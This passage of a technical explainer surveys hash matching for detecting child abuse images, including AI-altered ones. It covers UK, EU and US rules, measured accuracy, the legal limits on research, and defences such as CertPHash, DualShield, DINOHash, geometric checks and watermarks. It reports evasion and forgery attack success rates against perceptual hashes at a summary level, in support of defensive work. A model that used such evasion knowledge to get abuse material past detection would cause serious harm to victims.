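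Report Remove can also help block some images that matching would otherwise miss. If a child reports a picture before it appears online and an analyst finds that it meets the legal threshold, the IWF can work to block it in advance. An AI image made from a school photograph has no listed original, so a report may be the only way to get its hash onto a list before it spreads. This works only if the child knows about the picture and can provide it.

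### What the law requires

Britain already recommended hash matching for some services. Ofcom's *Statement* (16 November 2026) extends the recommendation to more services and clarifies that it covers pornography services where users share content. Small companies may not have the staff to build a matching system, but the IWF offers them a ready-made one, *Image Intercept*, which detects known abuse images.

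In the same statement, Ofcom recommends that certain services use technology to detect previously unidentified abuse images. This matters more for AI images because it covers the new scenes and edited holiday photographs that a hash list can't contain. Ofcom also recommends banning users who generate, share or upload abuse material.

The measures still had to pass through Parliament when the British government announced them under the headline *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026), and they belong to codes of practice. A service that follows the codes counts as meeting its legal duties, but it may choose other measures if it can show that they work. The government therefore overstated the measures somewhat when it described them as new laws that force pornography sites to use the technology.

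Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) of 18 May also recommends hash matching, in a separate measure, for intimate pictures shared without consent. The *Draft amendments to Illegal Content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* apply this measure to pornography services, file-sharing services and services with more than 700,000 monthly UK users if they are at high risk of this abuse. They also apply it to large services at medium risk. Ofcom suggests using a database such as StopNCII's, and expected the measure to come into force in autumn 2026.

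Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI "nudification" apps, which make a clothed person appear naked. The ban also covers AI-generated child abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It may reduce the number of new pictures, but it doesn't help platforms recognise existing ones. Criminal law governs possessing or sharing such pictures, and the IWF noted in its review of 2025 that AI-generated abuse images were not yet illegal in every member state, which a proposed directive would change.

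In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025, which is separate from NCMEC's service of the same name, gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate picture after someone reports that it was published without consent. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove any "known identical copies". The same rules apply to realistic AI forgeries of an identifiable person.

The word "identical" makes this duty narrow. On the strictest reading, a platform could meet it with a cryptographic hash, and resized copies would fall outside it. A broader reading would include copies that look the same, which a platform would need a perceptual hash to find. Neither reading plausibly includes a version that a generative model has visibly changed, so the person in the picture would have to find that version and report it separately to have it removed. A platform may do more than the Act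 requires.

### How accurate is matching in use?

False matches are easier to count than missed matches, because a reviewer can recognise a false match but never sees a copy that the software missed. Companies' transparency reports mostly count pictures removed, accounts closed and reports sent to NCMEC, all of which depend on a person or software having detected a picture.

The best-known accuracy figure for PhotoDNA is a false-match rate of one in 50 billion, which the European Commission repeated in 2022 when it proposed a law on abuse material. A service that checks uploads against a list of ten million entries would average one false match per 5,000 innocent uploads if this is a rate per comparison, but one per 50 billion if it is a rate per upload. The rate also depends on PhotoDNA's match threshold, which is undisclosed.

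Regulators have asked for better data. Under a temporary EU law from 2021, companies that scanned private messages for abuse material had to report their error rates every year. The European Commission reviewed the reports in 2023 and found that the companies had measured and presented their results differently, and that the data were insufficient to determine whether the scanning was proportionate.

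Police figures are even harder to interpret. NCMEC sent Ireland's police 4,192 referrals in 2020, according to data the Irish Council for Civil Liberties obtained from the police. The police confirmed 852 (20%) as abuse material and classed 471 (11%) as false positives. These figures don't show how many mistakes came from matching, because referrals can also come from classifiers or user complaints, and a picture that is illegal in one country may be legal in another.

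Researchers have tested PhotoDNA independently, but they used ordinary photographs and usually chose the thresholds themselves, so their results don't show how well it matches AI-altered abuse images in practice. Dalins and colleagues did use real police material for their work on PDQ in 2019, but people couldn't yet easily edit pictures with generative models.

### Why researchers use other pictures

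Most researchers can't test matching on abuse images because doing so would be a crime. In the UK, making or possessing an indecent photograph of a child is an offence, and courts treat downloading or copying a file as making one. The law provides defences, including for some work to prevent or investigate crime, but a university team can't assume that one applies. US federal law has no general exception for research.

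Researchers can test matching on an ordinary photograph by having a generative model edit it in various ways and checking which versions still match. Doing the same with an abuse image would create new abuse images, and permission to hold a police collection would not by itself make that acceptable.

Researchers have therefore used substitutes for abuse images, such as product listings and celebrity portraits. Pictures of consenting adults would be closer to the real material, but researchers would still have to check the results against that material to know how well they apply to it.

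### Who could run the missing test

An organisation that already handles abuse images lawfully could test hash matching on AI-altered images without creating any new ones. It would need altered images that analysts have already confirmed, each paired with the listed original it came from. Software would compute both hashes and record the distance between them. The organisation could then publish the share of pairs that fall within the usual matching threshold, broken down by how heavily the image was altered, without sharing the images themselves.

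The IWF is an obvious candidate, since it confirms AI-generated images and maintains a hash list. NCMEC and police forces also have access to confirmed material. Microsoft would have to allow the use of PhotoDNA, but its licence permits such child-safety work.

The hard part would be finding pairs of original and edited images without biasing the test. If analysts searched for originals with PDQ, they would mostly find pairs that PDQ can match, which would greatly inflate the detection rate. If they relied on recognising a victim or a room, they would miss edits that had changed the face or the setting. Computers seized by police may be a better source, because they can contain both the original picture and the edited versions, sometimes with records showing which came from which. Such a collection would overrepresent people who were caught, but the choice of pairs would not depend on the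 system being tested.

Ofcom's new recommendation could provide another source of data on missed matches in actual use. When a service's classifier flags an abuse image that the hash list missed, the body that receives the report could check whether the image derives from a listed one. Counting the images that do would give a minimum number of missed matches, because the classifier would miss some too.

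In Britain, the Online Safety Act lets Ofcom order a service to use accredited technology against terrorist or child abuse material, according to Ofcom's *Technology accreditation feasibility study report*. The UK government published its *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (CSEA means child sexual exploitation and abuse) on 4 September 2026. Ofcom, or another organisation it appoints, must now set up a process to accredit products that meet the standards.

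That process won't necessarily produce the missing figures. In May 2026 Ofcom backed accreditation by audit and rejected mandatory independent testing, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). An auditor could examine a developer's test records without anyone else running the software on abuse images. If those records cover only resized and recompressed copies, a product could be accredited without anyone knowing how well it detects AI-altered ones. The auditor could ask for results on altered images, but someone with lawful access to the images would have to run the test.

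## Which defences make matching more reliable?

Some defences make it much harder to evade neural fingerprints by adding faint, calculated noise to a picture, but nobody has shown that they help once a diffusion model has redrawn the whole picture. Most of these defences also need either the original picture or a chance to alter it before anyone shares it, and a platform with only a hash list has neither. Invisible watermarks remove the need to search for similar pictures, but someone has to add them before the picture spreads.

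### Training a hash with a guarantee

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change below a stated size can break a match, whatever method the attacker uses. Testing a hash against known attacks can't guarantee this, because a better attack may still succeed. In *CertPHash*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe what they call the first perceptual hashing system with certificates.

CertPHash is a neural network trained to reproduce the hashes that PhotoDNA or PDQ gives for original pictures, including when it is shown a cropped, rotated, recoloured or compressed copy. Its training calculates the full range of outputs that any small change to a picture could produce. A common alternative is to attack the network during training and correct its mistakes, but this covers only the attacks that the trainers happen to find.

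The paper illustrates this with a tiny network that multiplies its input by 2, then by 3, then by 4, and replaces negative numbers with zero after each of the first two steps. If the input is between −1 and 2, the first step gives −2 to 4, which becomes 0 to 4. The second gives 0 to 12 and the third gives 0 to 48, so no allowed input can produce a result outside 0 to 48. In a large network the ranges quickly become too wide to be useful, so the training has to keep them narrow.

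The training minimises a sum of three penalties:

$$L = L_{\text{evasion}} + \lambda L_{\text{collision}} + \mu L_{\text{function}}.$$

The first penalises the greatest distance an allowed change could put between a picture's hash and its target hash. The second applies when the hashes of two different pictures could fall within the match threshold. The third keeps the ranges stable early on, and its weight $\mu$ then falls to zero.

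Yang and colleagues tested the result on 10,000 photographs, letting every colour value change by up to 8 levels out of 255. All 10,000 were certified against evasion, compared with only 0.01% for a network they had trained against attacks in the usual way.

CertPHash also did well on ordinary edits, averaging 0.98 across 16 kinds, compared with 0.93 for PhotoDNA, 0.92 for PDQ and 0.84 for NeuralHash. This score is the chance that an edited copy is closer to its original than an unrelated picture is, so at 0.98 the order is still wrong for one pair in fifty. The score doesn't measure how many copies CertPHash would find at the strict threshold necessary for a large hash list.

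The paper's headline figures, 100% certified against evasion and 95% certified against collisions, come from different networks. The 100% figure is for a network that imitates PhotoDNA, evaluated on photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. The 95% figure is for a network that imitates PDQ, evaluated on handwritten digits because the collision calculation was too demanding for the larger network. The evaluation on digits also used a threshold of 90 differing bits, about three times Meta's limit.

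For photographs, the only evidence on collisions comes from attacks. Attacks that made larger changes than the training allowed for forged matches for 18.7% of pictures with CertPHash, compared with 89.8% with an ordinary network. CertPHash reduced evasion further, from 89.2% to 1.0%.

### Comparing noisy versions of both pictures

A service that adopted CertPHash would have to recompute its whole hash list from the original pictures. Yang and colleagues compared CertPHash hashes only with each other, so it isn't clear whether those hashes would match an existing PhotoDNA list. DualShield, which Sun and colleagues proposed in 2026, keeps an existing neural hash and changes how a service uses it.

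The first of its two parts runs during matching. The service adds random noise to the listed picture and to the upload, compares the two hashes, repeats this many times with new noise, and accepts the majority result. A calculated change that pushes one comparison just past the threshold may have little effect on the majority.

This also yields a certificate. If at least a share $p$ of noisy comparisons match, the majority will still match after any change to the upload smaller than

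$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in every colour value, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. Sun and colleagues set $\sigma$ to 0.1, or about 25 grey levels. At that setting, a pair that matches in 90% of noisy comparisons has a certified radius of 0.13, a pair that matches in 99% has a radius of 0.23, and a pair that matches in half has none.

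The formula works because a change to the upload moves its whole cloud of noisy versions by the same distance. In the worst case, a change of size $s$ lowers the matching share to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{s}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as $s$ is smaller than $R$.

The researchers report an average radius of about 0.3 for all eight hashes they tested, but this figure mostly reflects how they measured it. They estimated $p$ from 5,000 comparisons and required 99.9% confidence. Even if all 5,000 match, they can conclude only that $p$ is at least 0.9986, which caps the radius at 0.2993. Seven of the eight averages equal that cap. A million comparisons would raise the cap only to about 0.43.

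### How big is a radius of 0.3?

Sun and colleagues used colour pictures of 512 by 512 pixels, which contain 786,432 values. A change of size 0.3, spread evenly over all of them, averages

$$\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{786{,}432}}\times 255 \approx 0.09$$

of one grey level. Ordinary image files store only whole levels, so it may be easier to picture the limit as changing about 5,800 of the values, or 0.7%, by one level each.

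Generative edits change an image far more than the certificate covers. The encoder in *FLUX.1 Kontext* introduces a typical error of about 7 levels just by compressing and restoring a picture, before the model edits anything. That is roughly 80 times the certified average. The certificate also doesn't cover cropping or rotation, which move the content instead of adding a small amount to each value.

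CertPHash's guarantee is much larger, covering changes of up to 8 levels in every pixel value, but it applies to tiny pictures. When the typical error is 7 levels, many individual errors are above 8. Shrinking a picture to 64 by 64 would average some of them away, but a new background or a changed face would still exceed the limit wherever the model had drawn something different.

### DualShield's results, and who could use it

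In the second part of DualShield, which Sun and colleagues call hardening, the owner adds a faint pattern to the picture, calculated to make later matches more stable, and then publishes and registers only that version. The table shows how often attacks succeeded, averaged over the eight hashes and three attack sizes.

| Attacker | No defence | Noisy comparison | Noisy comparison and hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
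| White-box | 98.6% | 43.8% | 11.8% |
| Black-box | 20.6% | 18.0% | 1.3% |

The three attack sizes were roughly 130, 300 and 600 times the certified radius. With both parts of the defence in place, white-box attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time at the smallest size, 4.6% at the middle size and 30.8% at the largest. The largest changes badly damaged the pictures, leaving structural similarity at about 0.2. The researchers warn that a low success rate does not guarantee protection against stronger attacks. They also do not make clear how far the attacks accounted for the random noise. If the attacks largely ignored it, the defence is weaker than the table suggests.

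Hardening cannot help with abuse images already in circulation, or help someone reporting an intimate picture that a former partner has, because copies without the pattern already exist. It suits a news agency or photographer publishing new work, provided they accept the change in appearance. Structural similarity between the original and hardened versions averaged 0.99 for one hash but only 0.70 for another, where the change in texture was visible.

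The middle column is the relevant one for an existing hash list, but it doesn't show the large differences between results. With noisy comparison alone, white-box attacks on SSCD still succeeded between 56% and 98.7% of the time, depending on the size of the attack.

The service would also need the listed picture to add noise to it. An organisation that lawfully holds the originals could instead compute and share hashes of many noisy versions, but this would make the list hundreds or thousands of times longer. Processing uploads would also be slow. SSCD takes 2.7 milliseconds per picture on a graphics processor, according to Kazempourradi and colleagues. Sun and colleagues used 5,100 noisy copies for each certified comparison, which at that speed would take about 14 seconds per upload. They used 100 for a decision without a certificate, which would take about a quarter of a second.

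The additional missed copies may matter more than the additional computing. After the lightest crop in the test, ordinary SSCD missed 2% of copies. Noisy comparison raised this to 35%, and adding hardening raised it to 79%. A platform sees far more cropped pictures than pictures with calculated noise, so on SSCD the defence could easily lose more matches than it saves. The defence caused far fewer additional misses on other hashes. HybridHash, for example, missed 2% of the cropped copies with both noisy comparison and hardening.

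### The certified hash that matched everything

Two of the eight hashes in the DualShield study were CertPHash networks, one modelled on PhotoDNA and one on PDQ. Sun and colleagues used each to compare 2,000 pairs of unrelated photographs. The PDQ version matched every pair, with or without DualShield.

A loose threshold doesn't explain this, because Sun and colleagues allowed only 20% of the bits to differ, while Yang and colleagues had allowed 35% for their PDQ version. A more likely reason is that Yang and colleagues trained that version only on handwritten digits. If Sun and colleagues used the same network, it may give almost the same hash for every photograph. The certificates for digits could then be correct but not be useful for photographs.

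The PhotoDNA version, which was trained on photographs, wrongly matched 5.9% of the pairs. At that rate, an innocent upload would match about 59,000 entries on a list of a million. Sun and colleagues used the same threshold for all eight hashes. A stricter threshold for this network would reduce false matches, but it would also make evasion easier and shrink the certificates.

Including the PDQ version also lowers DualShield's average evasion rates. No attack on it succeeded once noisy comparison was in place, but this is little evidence of robustness because the hash matches everything. Excluding it raises average white-box evasion from 43.8% to 50.1% with noisy comparison alone, and from 11.8% to 13.5% with both parts of the defence.

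### DINOHash and other hardened hashes

DINOHash comes from research on tracing AI-generated pictures to the company whose model made them. In *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images*, Singhi, Yadav and colleagues (2025) reduce the 768 numbers that a DINOv2 network gives for a picture to 96 that vary independently, and keep only their signs as the hash. They also retrain the network on attacked pictures. They report that DINOHash preserved 12% more bits on average than the best earlier hashes and watermarks. They say this training makes both evasion and forgery extremely difficult, even for an attacker with the full network.

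Later tests contradict the claim about evasion. In the DualShield study, white-box attacks evaded undefended DINOHash every time, at all three sizes. DINOHash also did poorly on ordinary edits. In the October 2026 benchmark, it found 23.7% of altered copies at a rate of one false match per ten million comparisons, less than half as many as PDQ.

DINOHash's short code is probably part of the reason. If its 96 bits were independent coin tosses, a service could allow 22 differing bits and stay below one false match in ten million. Photographs of similar products probably share many bits, which forces a stricter threshold and misses more copies. DINOHash still ranked the original first for 76.9% of queries, so the threshold caused much of the loss.

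Singhi and colleagues also propose keeping the hashes encrypted while the system compares them. Several organisations would have to cooperate to decrypt a result. This would address leaked hash lists and the reconstruction of pictures from hashes. But anyone who has a registered picture and the public network can compute the picture's hash directly, which undermines the paper's claim that forged matches are impossible because an attacker never sees the stored hashes.

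In 2024, Madden and colleagues suggested adding randomness to PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash hashes. This could make query results less informative to a black-box attacker, but someone with a copy of the hash function can run it without the randomness. A related design, RD-PHash, resisted attacks better than CertPHash according to *RDPHash Slides*, which list a formal certificate as future work.

### What a secret key protects

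A secret key protects a stored fingerprint better than it protects a match. Kazempourradi and colleagues also ran their thumbnail test on the keyed 256-bit version of DINOv2. With the right key, 0.8% of the thumbnails identified the correct picture among 5,000, about 40 times the rate expected by chance. With a wrong key, the model produced only an average-looking picture and did no better than chance.

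The key reduced detection of altered copies from 61.2% with the full fingerprint to 51.9% with the keyed code. PDQ with its mirrored and rotated versions, also at 256 bits, detected 54.6%, but the keyed code ranked the original first for 83.2% of queries, compared with 62.3% for PDQ. Since the key did nothing to prevent evasion, it suits a registry concerned about leaks better than a platform trying to catch altered copies.

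### Using two hashes

Requiring two hashes to match makes forgery harder but misses more copies. Accepting a match under either hash catches at least as many copies as the better hash alone, with a false-match rate no higher than the sum of the two hashes' rates.

The October 2026 benchmark offers some support for combining fingerprints. A service that accepted a match from either DINOv2 or PDQ would have caught every picture altered to evade the three neural networks together, because none of those pictures evaded PDQ. The benefit for ordinary edits is less certain, because the researchers didn't report how many copies were found by at least one of two fingerprints, and PDQ fails on most of the crops and rotations that are difficult for DINOv2.

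The pairing might help more with whole-picture diffusion edits, but PDQ is still untested on those.

### Checking the geometry

A geometric check compares an upload with a possible original found by fingerprint matching. Software finds distinctive points in both pictures, such as corners, and pairs those that look alike. It then looks for one transformation of the whole image, such as a shift, rotation or change of size, that aligns many of the pairs. Two pictures that merely have a similar layout should have few pairs that align.

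Kazempourradi and colleagues compared strict and loose thresholds, using a second check that required at least 12 agreeing points. At the strict threshold, this check removed about four in ten of the smaller DINOv2 model's false matches and half of PDQ's, while detection fell by less than 1.5 percentage points.

The geometric check did not help find more copies. The researchers loosened the fingerprint threshold for DINOv2 and used the check to remove the extra false matches. To keep false matches in the calibration data at the original level, they had to require 266 agreeing points, and detection fell to 26.8%.

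Most of the remaining false matches were near-copies, whose points agree because the pictures share content. The check may therefore do better on a varied collection, where it could reject pairs that share only a white background, like the shoe and the memory card. It should also reject most forged matches, because they look nothing like the listed picture, but the benchmark did not test this.

When only one region of a picture had been edited, two versions of the geometric alignment software lined up 95.6% and 99.0% of the edited pictures with their originals. A picture that has been entirely redrawn could be much harder to align, because a diffusion model replaces the fine detail that many of the alignment points depend on. As with DualShield, the service needs the original picture.

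### Do watermarks do better?

An invisible watermark is a faint pattern in a picture that carries a number. Detection software reads the number from a copy and looks it up, so the service doesn't have to search for the most similar picture. *DINOHash* (2025), a workshop paper on the hash described above, argues that hashing is inherently more secure than watermarking because it leaves the picture unchanged, so an attacker has no mark to remove.

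Kazempourradi and colleagues compared watermarking and fingerprinting on the same pictures. They added a TrustMark watermark to their registered product photographs and applied the benchmark's ordinary edits. The watermark software recovered the correct number from 62% of the edited copies, and the smaller DINOv2 model identified 61%. At least one of the two succeeded on 69% of the copies, or 78% when the winner of the 2021 contest replaced DINOv2.

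Together, the watermark and DINOv2 would have covered about 85% if they had failed independently. They covered less because they often failed on the same copies. Neither survived large crops, larger rotations, screenshots or being placed on another photograph. The watermark did better with noise and added text, and DINOv2 did better with borders and slight rotation.

Watermarks can also produce false alarms. TrustMark's detector reported a mark in at least one version of 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked pictures, depending on the model. Its error correction turns some random bits into a valid number, but that number can take about $2^{61}$ values. If unmarked pictures produced random numbers, the chance of one matching any of a million registered numbers would be less than one in a trillion. A service should therefore act only when the number belongs to a registered picture.

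Shorter numbers don't have this advantage. The WAM watermark can be read from a small part of a picture, which could help when someone pastes that part into a new scene. After a crop that left a quarter of the picture, the software read 96.4% of WAM's bits correctly, but it read TrustMark's bits no better than chance. However, WAM carries only 32 bits, so if a service read a number from every upload and compared it with a million registered numbers, about one unmarked picture in 4,300 would match by chance.

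Adding a watermark can change an image's fingerprint enough to prevent a match. After marking, 62.0% of pictures no longer matched their unmarked originals under the ISCC Image-Code and 17.7% under SSCD, compared with 5.7% for DINOv2 and 0.3% for PDQ. A service that uses both watermarks and fingerprints should probably compute the fingerprint from the marked version, since people will copy that version.

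### Watermarks after a generative edit

The test that produced the 69% included no generative edits. Earlier research suggests that faint watermarks may not survive them, because editing removes the fine patterns that many of these marks rely on. In their 2024 benchmark, W-Bench, Lu and colleagues tested eleven watermarks against regeneration, edits to whole images and single regions, and video made from still images. They also designed their own watermark, VINE, around a pretrained diffusion model.

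Kazempourradi and colleagues cite a proof by Zhao and colleagues that regeneration removes pixel-level invisible marks. The reasoning is roughly the reverse of that behind DualShield's certificate. An invisible mark changes a picture only slightly, so the marked and unmarked versions are nearly identical. With enough added noise, the possible noisy versions of each overlap so much that no detector can reliably tell which picture was marked. A model that then reconstructs the picture cannot restore the difference.

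The proof applies less strongly to a mark built into a picture's layout or subject, because the noise needed to hide the mark would also destroy much of the picture. Adding such a mark to an existing photograph would visibly change it. A generator can build the mark in while generating a picture, but this method only labels new pictures.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark synthetic pictures in a machine-readable way. Since 2 December 2026 this has also applied to systems that were already on the market that August. The Act does not specify a method or a threshold. A platform could learn from a general mark that a model made the picture, but not which photograph it came from or whether it shows abuse. Someone who runs a model on their own computer may also be able to leave the mark out.

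Most known harmful images never carried a watermark, and nobody can add one to the copies people already have. Watermarks could do more for ordinary photographs that someone might misuse later. If a social network marked every picture its users posted, an image editor that could read the mark might block attempts to undress the person in it, and a platform might trace a version in which only one region had changed. A pixel-level mark would probably be lost if a model redrew the whole picture.
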